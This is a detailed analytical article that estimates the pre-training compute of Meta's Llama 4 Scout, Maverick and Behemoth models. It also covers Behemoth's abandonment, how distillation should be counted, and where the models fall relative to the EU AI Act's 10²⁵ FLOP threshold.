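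On the other hand, long contexts take much less compute with block attention than they did for Llama 3, so Meta had less reason to delay them. Wolfe thinks the 256K context length applies to pre-training in general and suggests Meta needed it for images, since Meta trained the models on inputs with up to 48 images.

The GPU-hours all but rule out the possibility that Scout trained on all 40 trillion tokens at the full 256K context. To do that in 5.0 million GPU-hours, each GPU would have had to average 462 trillion FLOP/s, well above Behemoth's 390 trillion. If Scout's GPUs could average at most 390 trillion and the remaining tokens had an 8K context, at most about two-thirds of its tokens were at 256K.

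Comparing the two models gives a tighter estimate. Scout took 15% more GPU-hours per token than Maverick, although both have the same number of active parameters. If Maverick trained only at 8K context and the chips ran equally fast in both runs, Scout's extra hours would mean that it trained on about a fifth of its tokens at 256K context, which would bring its total to 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both assumptions are shaky, though. Scout has experts in every layer and Maverick in every other layer, so training Scout requires moving tokens between chips twice as often. This could explain the extra hours even if Scout wasn't trained on any long texts. Hugging Face's launch post says that Meta pre-trained both models at 256K, whereas Meta's announcement says this only of Scout. If Hugging Face is right, Maverick needs a correction too, and we can infer little about either model's share from the difference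 in hours. Under the same 390 trillion limit, at most 40% of Maverick's tokens can have been at full length.

All these corrections may also be too high. If Meta blocked attention between unrelated documents, as it did for Llama 3.1, a 256K context full of web pages would take little more compute per token than a short one, and only books, large code files and other long inputs would need the full correction. Meta hasn't said whether it used such a mask for Llama 4.

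### A range for each model

Pre-training Scout took between 3.9 and 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower end counts only the weight matrices used in multiplications and leaves out attention, and the upper end is the most compute the GPU-hours allow. The true figure is more likely between 4.1 and 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because that range covers cases from very little attention compute to a fifth of the tokens being trained at a 256K context length.

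The range for Maverick is 2.1 to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and most likely 2.2 to 2.7 × 10²⁴. The Scout and Maverick ranges are wider than the one for the 405B model, mainly because Meta didn't publish the training speed or context schedule for these runs. They assume that the token counts cover all of pre-training. If Meta left mid-training out of those counts, the 6ND figures are too low, but the limits from the GPU-hours still hold as long as the hours include mid-training.

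Even at the top of its range, Scout's pre-training compute is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Post-training would have to add at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout to reach the threshold, which is probably more than Maverick's entire pre-training took.

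## How much compute did Llama 4 Behemoth take, and what became of it?

If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 37% more than Llama 3.1 405B took and about 13 times Scout's total. But Meta never said Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, and the model was still in training when Meta published these numbers.

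### Do the parameter counts fit together?

Meta hasn't published Behemoth's width, number of layers or expert size, so nobody outside Meta can calculate its 288 billion active parameters from those dimensions, as we did for Scout. We can still check the headline numbers against one another.

If Behemoth has Scout's layout, in which each token uses one of 16 routed experts plus a shared one, its total parameter count includes 15 experts that the active count leaves out. Dividing the difference between the 2 trillion total and the 288 billion active parameters by 15 gives about 114 billion parameters per expert, summed across all layers. Subtracting one routed expert and a shared expert of the same size from the active count leaves about 60 billion for attention, the vocabulary tables and everything else, which is plausible. This doesn't confirm the layout, because two routed experts per token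 and no shared one would fit about as well.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late April 2025 that Behemoth had more than 2 trillion total parameters, while Meta's announcement said "nearly two trillion". The difference doesn't affect the compute estimate, which uses active rather than total parameters.

### How many tokens did it read?

Meta says its data mixture contained at least 30 trillion tokens, but some readers take that as the number Behemoth was trained on. Lockwood, for example, writes in his online notes on Llama 4 that Behemoth trained on over 30 trillion tokens.

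Scout's count of about 40 trillion tokens shows why that is unsafe. Meta describes the mixture as more than double the one for Llama 3, and twice 15.6 trillion is 31.2 trillion. If the mixture had held 40 trillion tokens, Meta would probably have advertised a bigger number. So the mixture most likely held not much more than 30 trillion tokens, and Scout was trained on some of them more than once.

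Behemoth needn't have matched Scout's token count, though, because each extra token takes 17 times as much compute in the larger model. At 30 trillion tokens, Behemoth would have been trained on about 104 tokens per active parameter, compared with 39 for the 405B model and more than 2,300 for Scout. Developers often train small models for much longer than is efficient because the result is cheap to run. The LessWrong discussion *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* describes Behemoth as compute-optimal at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, meaning that its size and data are balanced to get the lowest error for that amount of compute. Training on 30 trillion tokens would therefore have been sensible, but this isn't evidence that Meta did so.

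A rough lower limit on Behemoth's training compute is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Behemoth was Maverick's teacher, and for more than half of Maverick's training data, Meta reused outputs that Behemoth had produced during its own pre-training. Maverick was trained on 22 trillion tokens, and training on half that many would have taken Behemoth 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit would be lower if the 22 trillion tokens include a lot of repeated data.

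The highest published estimate is from Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, an article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. They believe Behemoth needed three to four times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, or 45 to 60 trillion. (They write "3-4x order of magnitude", which can't be literal, since three orders of magnitude more would be 15,000 trillion.) They don't give a source.

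| Tokens read | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B | GPU-hours at 390 trillion FLOP/s | Days on 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.9× | 25 million | 32 |
| 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4× | 37 million | 48 |
| 40 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.8× | 49 million | 64 |
| 45 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.1× | 55 million | 72 |
| 60 trillion | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 2.7× | 74 million | 96 |

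Behemoth's training compute would exceed that of Llama 3.1 405B after about 22 trillion tokens. Behemoth very probably did take more compute, but Meta's published figures don't quite prove it.

According to Meta's announcement, the company removed 95% of Behemoth's examples for supervised fine-tuning, a part of post-training. This didn't reduce the pre-training data. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports in its account of the training that Meta removed 95% of the examples for Behemoth, which could be mistaken for a cut to the pre-training data.

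The table leaves out the compute for attention, which can't be calculated without Behemoth's dimensions. At a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 12% for Scout and 4% for the 405B model. Behemoth's active parameter count is between theirs, so attention probably adds between 4% and 12%, plus something for any training on long texts.

Post-training is missing too, and Meta says it used large-scale reinforcement learning. Generating a trillion tokens and then training on them, at 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, would add 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is as much as Maverick's whole pre-training, but only about 4% of the 30-trillion-token estimate for Behemoth.

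### Could the chips have done it?

At 390 trillion FLOP/s each, 32,000 GPUs perform 1.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would reach 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 48 days, or 47 if "32K" means 32,768.

The real run probably took longer. Averaged over all the GPU-hours on its model card, the 405B run was 15% slower than Meta reported. If Behemoth was slower by the same percentage, it would have averaged about 332 trillion FLOP/s and taken 56 days.

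This check is much weaker than the one for the 405B model. Meta hasn't published Behemoth's GPU-hours or the dates of the run, so any total in the table matches some length of training. The calculation does show that the hardware could easily have performed 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It also suggests how much Meta left off the model card, since 37 million GPU-hours is five times the figure for Scout and Maverick together.

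News reports don't narrow the range either. Behemoth was still in training on April 5, 2025, and The New York Times reported in mid-July that Meta had finished training it. At the stated speed, Meta could have processed about 62 trillion tokens in those 100 days, enough to reach even the top of Patel and colleagues' range.

### Was the utilization high?

Meta writes that it trained efficiently in FP8 while "ensuring high model FLOPs utilization". Yet 390 trillion FLOP/s is only about 20% of the H100's FP8 peak, half the share of the BF16 peak that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports for the 405B run. (Meta's announcement doesn't name the chip Behemoth used, but H100s are the natural assumption because Meta used them for Scout and Maverick.)

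The absolute speeds are more telling. Despite the faster number format, each GPU did 2.5% *less* useful arithmetic per second than in the 405B run on 16,384 chips. Something used up the whole of the potential gain. The larger cluster probably accounts for part of it, and the mixture of experts for more. Patel and colleagues point out that tokens bound for experts on other servers have to cross the network between servers, which is slower than the links inside one. Meta's engineers describe the same kind of bottleneck in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025). Older communication software limits speed and adds delay at this scale, so they wrote a replacement, NCCLX, and tested it on Llama 4. (The title refers to the clusters the software can handle. Meta's figure for Behemoth's pre-training is still 32K.)

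Meta may have used the word "high" because it divided by the BF16 peak, which gives 39%, close to its Llama 3 figures, or because it was comparing Behemoth with other mixture-of-experts models. Scout and Maverick ran even more slowly, although their averages include lost time and Behemoth's 390 trillion probably doesn't. Developers also tend to keep some operations in 16 bits when they train in FP8, so the chips probably couldn't have reached 1,979 trillion.

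But 20% is low by the ordinary definition. Reading Meta's phrase as 40% of the FP8 peak would double the compute estimate for a given number of GPU-hours.

### "High-precision" and "preliminary"

Epoch AI rates its estimate of Behemoth's training compute as high-precision, but describes it as preliminary in the accompanying note because the model was still in training. The two labels apply to different parts of the calculation.

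The label "high-precision" fits the method, because Epoch AI multiplied a published parameter count by a published amount of data. For many closed models, it has to work backwards from test scores instead. The parameter count of 288 billion is also precise, since rounding to the nearest billion adds an error of at most 0.2%.

"Preliminary" is a fair description of the token count, which is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the group now defines its database's confidence ratings by 90% intervals, and even the best rating allows for an error of a factor of three. For Behemoth, that would mean a range of 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which covers every row of the table. The estimate for the 405B model has the same rating on Epoch AI's list, although it is far more certain.

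It is unclear what "still training" meant in April, because Meta already had benchmark scores for Behemoth and described its post-training in some detail. Pre-training may have been over, with only reinforcement learning continuing, in which case the token count was already final. Meta may equally have post-trained an early copy while the main run continued.

### How Meta gave it up

Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, at its first AI conference for developers. It moved its internal target to June and then to the fall or later, according to *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025), the text of a Wall Street Journal report that relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff worried that it wouldn't match Meta's public claims about it. A Meta spokesman declined to comment.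 *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

Two weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had sounded optimistic on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said Behemoth was Meta's first model near the frontier. He also said the model was so big that Meta had needed new infrastructure just to post-train it, and that the company was still working out how an average developer could use it.

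In June Meta announced a superintelligence lab and brought in Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer. The following month The New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* (2025) relays that the talks were preliminary and that any change needed Zuckerberg's approval. The Behemoth teams had already stopped running new tests. Analytics India Magazine, citing the same Times report, adds that Meta had finished training the model but delayed its release because of poor internal performance.

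At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on superintelligence that, because of the risks, Meta might have to be more selective about which models it opened up (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

By August 19 the Times was reporting that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Coverage by other outlets adds little independent support. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* relies on the Times. EMARKETER's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures* cites the trade paper DigiTimes for the claim that early tests had been underwhelming.

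The compute estimate depends on whether Meta cancelled the run or only the release. Lockwood writes that Meta "aborted" Behemoth, which could suggest unfinished training, but his source is the July Times article, which reported that training was complete. If the Times was right, a total as low as 20 trillion tokens is less likely, because Meta would have had little reason to plan a run that used only two-thirds of its data.

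Meta then moved on to other models. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* described a coming model, codenamed Avocado, that Meta might keep closed and sell access to. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Muse Spark, the first new model after the reorganization, came out in 2026 and was proprietary. In July, Meta released an upgrade, which it describes in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*.

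As of December 2026, Meta has not released Behemoth. It returned to open releases in August 2026 with a small model, the 30B-parameter Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026), which has about 1.5% of Behemoth's total parameters.

### What went wrong in the run?

Patel and colleagues give the most detailed technical account. They blame the attention design, the routing of tokens to experts, the data, and poor preparation. They present all four as what they believe happened and don't name their sources.

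The authors criticize Behemoth's block attention, which Scout and Maverick also use in most layers. A reasoning model may write out a chain of thought longer than one block, and they argue that Behemoth had trouble following its own reasoning across block boundaries. They think the layers with full attention didn't make up for this, and that Meta lacked the long-context tests that would have exposed the problem early. The same weakness should have affected Scout and Maverick, and Meta released both, so it can't be the whole reason for holding Behemoth back.

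The routing problem is more specific to the run. In the usual method, called token choice, the model picks the best-scoring experts for each token. Popular experts then get too many tokens, while others sit idle and learn little. Patel and colleagues report that Meta began with the reverse method, expert choice, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. With T tokens in a batch, E experts and an average of K experts per token, each expert takes

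N = K × T / E

tokens. Every expert has the same amount of work, so the chips stay evenly busy. The drawback is that several experts may pick the same token while other tokens get none.

Expert choice is also poorly suited to generating text. In training, an expert might choose from 128,000 tokens at once, including tokens that come later in the same text. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, so the experts have almost nothing to choose from and no later tokens to use. Models trained this way usually have to finish training with token choice. According to the article, Meta switched partway through and ended up with a worse model than if it had used token choice from the start.

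The switch needn't affect the 6ND estimate. Under both expert choice and token choice, the experts process K × T tokens in all, so the average number of active parameters stays the same as long as K does. But the switch could affect the hardware check. Expert choice tends to run faster, so if Meta measured its 390 trillion FLOP/s before the switch, the rest of the run may have been slower.

Patel and colleagues say that Meta switched its data source mid-run, from public collections such as Common Crawl to pages gathered by its own web crawler, and then struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates. This is another reason to be careful about using the token count to measure what Behemoth learned, because training on a duplicate page takes as much compute as training on a new one, even if the model learns less from it.

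The last complaint is that Meta put design changes into the big run without first testing each one separately in small models. Meta's announcement describes a technique, MetaP, for choosing settings, such as learning rates, that carry over to larger models, but this technique doesn't show whether a new kind of routing is a good idea.

If Meta had to go back to an earlier checkpoint after either change, it would have spent compute that an estimate based on the final token count leaves out. The reporting does not show whether that happened.

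### What can an unreleased model prove?

Every input to the compute estimate for Behemoth comes from Meta's announcement. Its weights aren't public, so outsiders can't confirm its parameter count as they can for Scout and Maverick. The number of training tokens is a larger uncertainty, and access to the weights wouldn't resolve it.

The estimate is still good evidence of the scale at which Meta was training in 2025. Behemoth almost certainly passed 10²⁵ FLOP, since even training on 6 trillion tokens would have been enough. The most likely total is around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of the plausible token counts give a total between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 6.9 × 10²⁵. Patel and colleagues' higher figures can't be ruled out.

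It is much weaker evidence of what that compute achieved. Meta reported that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but nobody outside Meta can repeat the tests. Meta's own staff reportedly had doubts. Dow Jones also recounts that, in the same month, Meta submitted a customized Llama 4 model to a popular chatbot leaderboard but released a different version to the public. Even if the Behemoth scores are accurate, they describe the model in early April, when it may have had considerable training left.

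The reported failure is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Dow Jones, some researchers saw the delays at Meta and other companies as a sign that progress was slowing across the field. But if Patel and colleagues are right about the changes to routing and data, Behemoth's disappointing results may reflect how Meta ran the training more than what 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve.

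## Can a distilled mixture-of-experts model be compared with a dense one?

The totals of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Maverick and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B each count the pre-training of a single model. But unlike the 405B model, which learned only from its data, Maverick also learned from Behemoth's outputs, and its total excludes the compute used to train Behemoth and generate those outputs.

### How Maverick learned from Behemoth

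In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from both the actual next token and the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. These probabilities show which wrong answers were nearly right, which may be why distillation helps, although researchers don't agree on the reason.

The teacher must run a forward pass over the text to produce the probabilities. For Behemoth, this takes 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, more than five times the compute needed to train Maverick on the same token.

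Meta avoided much of this computation by reusing predictions from Behemoth's own pre-training for most of Maverick's data. It ran extra forward passes through Behemoth only for data added for Maverick. Meta calls this method codistillation.

Meta doesn't explain how it passed the teacher model's predictions to Maverick. Llama 4 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so storing every probability at two bytes each would take about 400 kilobytes per token of training data, or more than 4 exabytes for half of Maverick's data. Meta probably either trained the two models at the same time or kept only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

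It is less clear how much Behemoth contributed to Scout's training. Meta credits distillation for both Scout and Maverick in general terms but describes the procedure only for Maverick.

### Three ways to count

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study mostly by Apple researchers, split the compute of distillation into three parts. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, their formula becomes:

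total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, with S for the student and T for the teacher. The terms are the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's data, and the teacher's own training. Busbridge and colleagues include or drop the last two depending on the situation. For Maverick, the terms are:

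student's training: 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

teacher's predictions: 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

teacher's training: 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The last figure assumes 30 trillion training tokens for Behemoth.

| What the count includes | Maverick (FLOP) | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.06× |
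| Student and the extra forward passes | up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ | up to 0.23× |
| Student and forward passes on all 22 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.4× |
| Student and the teacher's whole training | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4× |

The second row reflects what Meta did. If Meta reused predictions for more than half of the data, the extra passes covered fewer than 11 trillion tokens and took less than 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding that compute to the last row as well would raise the total to at most 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

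The student-only count is the easiest to apply consistently, because developers of closed models rarely say whether they used a teacher. Epoch AI counts this way, so its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Behemoth but neither of the smaller Llama 4 models. Counting only the student also makes sense when the teacher has other uses, since the developer would have trained it anyway. But a developer without a teacher like Behemoth couldn't have reproduced Maverick with 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

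Adding the teacher's forward passes gives the compute a developer would need to train one more student from a teacher it already has. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends this count when the teacher is frozen, meaning that it is no longer being trained. Behemoth was still being trained, but nothing in Meta's account suggests that it was trained on Maverick's outputs, so the same reasoning seems to apply. However, counting forward passes for all 22 trillion tokens adds to Maverick's total the compute for predictions that Behemoth was making anyway.

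The argument for counting the teacher's training compute is that Maverick depended on it. The first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is to count all the compute a project uses. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff from Google DeepMind, argues that the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. It cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The argument is stronger because Meta decided not to release Behemoth, whose main public product is now the models it taught.

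Including a teacher model's training compute in its student's total risks double counting. If Behemoth also taught Scout, its 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be included in both students' totals. The compute Meta used for the whole family is the sum of the three training runs, about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, plus the extra forward passes.

Student ability also doesn't rise at a fixed rate with the teacher's training compute. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicted the students' error to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own prediction error, and beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse. When they counted the teacher's training compute toward a single student's total, training without distillation always produced a better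 model of the same size for the same total compute.

Their models were dense and far smaller than Behemoth, so the exact numbers may not carry over. If the general result still holds, treating Maverick as a 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model would make it look like a poor use of compute, even though Meta had planned to spread Behemoth's training compute over several models. A measure of how efficiently Meta trained the student should include the extra forward passes but not Behemoth's training.

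### What the GPU-hours leave out

The model card's totals of 7.38 million GPU-hours and 1,999 tons of CO₂ equivalent (the latter as reproduced by Microsoft) exclude the training of Behemoth, the teacher model. Training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 37 million more GPU-hours. At the same emissions per GPU-hour, that would add about 10,000 tons.

Maverick's listed 2.38 million GPU-hours probably also leave out most of the forward passes by its teacher, Behemoth. At 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, running Behemoth would take 9 million GPU-hours for all 22 trillion tokens, or 4.5 million for 11 trillion. If Maverick's GPUs had all run at that speed, the hours left after training Maverick itself would have been enough for Behemoth to process only about 1.9 trillion tokens. Either Meta needed few extra passes, or it recorded them elsewhere.

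### Which side of the EU threshold?

The choice of count matters legally, because crossing the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk and brings extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but they lose those exemptions if their model poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

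Maverick is below the threshold if one counts the student alone, and above it if one adds forward passes on all its data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what belongs in the total:

| Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Training a parent model used in distillation |
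| Forward passes that generate private synthetic data, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts it from | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers |
| | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| | Experiments that contribute only lessons for the researchers |
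| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission says the list of exclusions may change.

"Parent model" here means the teacher, so the guidelines exclude Behemoth's training compute. They would include it if Meta had started Maverick from Behemoth's weights instead of training it on Behemoth's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) are concerned about this sort of gap and list distillation among the legal loopholes in compute thresholds.

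The guidelines don't specify how to treat the teacher's forward passes. The extra passes probably count, since they contributed to Maverick's capabilities and weren't part of training Behemoth. Including them gives at most 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training. To reach 10²⁵ through reinforcement learning, Meta would have needed to generate and train on about 10 trillion tokens, which seems unlikely. Attention compute could more easily bring the total to 10²⁵. With Maverick at the top of its range and 12% added to Behemoth's passes, the total would be slightly over the threshold.

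The reused predictions are harder to classify. They came from training a parent model, which suggests excluding their compute. But if stored probabilities are "synthetic data", the forward passes that produced them count, and Maverick's total rises to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's 30% allowance for error would not bring that below the threshold. The exclusion for parent models seems to fit better, because "synthetic data" usually means generated text and Behemoth only scored existing text.

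Erben and colleagues don't resolve this either, and they list distillation as an open problem. They include distillation among the things to count, but their test for what to count is whether a calculation depends on the current state of the model being trained. Behemoth's predictions on a fixed text don't depend on Maverick, and Meta could reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary.

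A post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge says that the count for a distilled model includes the FLOP used to create the original model, which contradicts the guidelines' explicit exclusion. The confusion may come from a separate passage on a model's "lifecycle", where the Commission treats everything a developer does with a model after its large pre-training run as work on the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that under the draft, a developer's own changes could create a new model.

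Maverick had a large pre-training run of its own, so it is hard to defend treating it as just a later version of Behemoth. If it were one, it would share Behemoth's total training compute and be well over the threshold.

Even a clear compute total wouldn't settle Maverick's status under the EU AI Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Meta released Maverick before August 2, 2025, so any duties under these rules apply only from August 2, 2027.

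Meta's license withholds rights to Llama 4 from people living in the EU and companies based there, but lets them use products that contain the model. According to Orrick, a developer that clearly excludes the EU may avoid being treated as the provider there, but only if the exclusion also covers products built on the model.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one captures too many older models. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, every count of Maverick's training compute would fall below the new threshold.

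### Training past the optimal point

The two models also divided their compute differently between model size and training data. Busbridge and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a given amount of training compute. Meta estimated from small runs that the best ratio for a model the size of the 405B was about 41.

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
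|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (at 30 trillion tokens) | 104 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,294 | 55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,353 | 367 |

By these rules of thumb, Maverick's 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have trained a dense model of roughly 100 to 140 billion parameters on 3 to 4 trillion tokens. That model would take six to eight times as much compute as Maverick to generate each token. This difference matters for a widely used model, because generating text usually takes more compute in total than pre-training did.

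Each extra token improves a small model less than the previous one did. A FLOP late in Scout's training therefore probably reduced its error less than a FLOP in the 405B run did, so comparing raw totals overstates Scout's effective compute relative to the 405B model's.

However, the ratio of tokens to active parameters exaggerates the difference. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, but a mixture of experts can also store what it learns in the experts that a given token doesn't use. Measured by total parameters, Maverick's ratio is close to the 405B model's, while Scout's is still far above the usual optimum. It isn't obvious which ratio is right for a mixture of experts, and the best value may lie between the two.

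### How much does sparsity help?

Meta doesn't say how much better a mixture of experts is than a dense model for the same training compute. A proper test would train both kinds of model on the same data with the same compute and without a teacher model. Meta hasn't published such a test for Llama 4, so the nearest evidence is the scores it reports for the models before fine-tuning.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
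|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP, student only) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.3 | 85.2 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 53.8 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 41.6 | 53.5 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 66.4 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 29.9 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 31.7 |

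Maverick beat the 405B model on four of the five tests with a seventeenth of the compute. That improvement can't all be credited to its mixture-of-experts design, because Maverick was also distilled from a teacher model, trained on newer data and built with whatever Meta had learned since Llama 3.1. On the other hand, its long training on a small number of active parameters made less efficient use of compute.

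The result also depends on how much of Behemoth's compute is counted toward Maverick's. Adding Behemoth's forward passes on all 22 trillion tokens cuts Maverick's compute advantage over the 405B model from a factor of 17 to about 2.5. If Behemoth's whole training is included, Maverick took more compute than the 405B model.

The comparison between Scout and Llama 3.1 70B may be less affected by distillation, since Meta says little about any use of it in training Scout. Scout scored higher on all five tests with about a third less compute, though its lead on general knowledge was only 0.3 points. These results are consistent with a moderate gain from sparsity, but better data could explain them equally well.

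Comparing Scout with Maverick removes some of these differences, because the two models belong to the same generation and use the same number of parameters per token. Maverick did better on every test with 45% less compute than Scout. But it also had nearly four times as many total parameters and a documented teacher model, and the separate effects of these two factors can't be determined from the scores.

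Scores after fine-tuning would be even less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the finished Maverick leads the finished 405B model by 69.8 to 49.0. Post-training can raise such scores a lot with little compute. Epoch AI's article with the Google DeepMind writers gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 77% on that test against 48% for GPT-4o. They think o1 was probably built on GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. o1 also uses more compute on each answer.

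### FP8 changes the speed, not the count

Meta trained the 405B model in BF16 and Behemoth in FP8. The difference doesn't affect 6ND, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers is still one operation. FP8 lets a chip do more operations per second, so the same FLOP total may take fewer GPU-hours.

FLOP could still be a poor basis for comparison if a model learns less from each operation at lower precision. Erben and colleagues say the difference is marginal, but their example compares 32-bit with 16-bit training. Meta says it trained Llama 4 in FP8 without losing quality, though it has not published the comparison.

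Erben and colleagues make an exception for models such as BitNet, which use one-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions. They suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall to 0.16 for these models. They get this figure by dividing 6 by the roughly 38-fold energy saving, so it reflects energy use rather than the number of operations. Applied consistently, the same method would also lower the multiplier for FP8 training, and Behemoth's total would no longer be comparable with that of the 405B model.

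## How are closed models' figures estimated, and how do Meta's compare?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't publish the inputs to the 6ND rule for their leading models, so Epoch AI estimates their training compute from weaker evidence. The strongest of this evidence is information about the chips and how long they ran, followed by the developer's statements about training cost, and finally the finished model's test scores.

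### Hardware and duration

Estimates for closed models use the same calculation that served as a check on Meta's runs, but some of the inputs have to come from news reports, executives' remarks or guesswork. Epoch AI says on its methods page that if a developer hasn't named its chip, an estimator can assume one from the institution and the year, and can often guess the number format too.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware used and the length of the training run. It used a similar method for xAI's Grok 3.

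Meta's models show how much error this method can introduce even when the GPU-hours are known. Applying Epoch AI's typical utilization of 30% to 50% to the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the top of that range is 45% above the 6ND figure. For Llama 4 Scout, the same method gives 5.3 to 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is up to 2.2 times the 6ND figure. Applying the same percentages to the FP8 peak of Scout's chips would give up to 4.4 times the 6ND figure. For a closed model, the number of chips and the length of the run are also uncertain.

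Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of Grok 3's training compute. Its 2025 list gave 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labeled the estimate high-precision. A later table gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a lower-confidence label.

### Stated training cost

Dividing a training cost by the price of a GPU-hour gives the number of GPU-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute this way, using prices from Scaleway, a French cloud provider.

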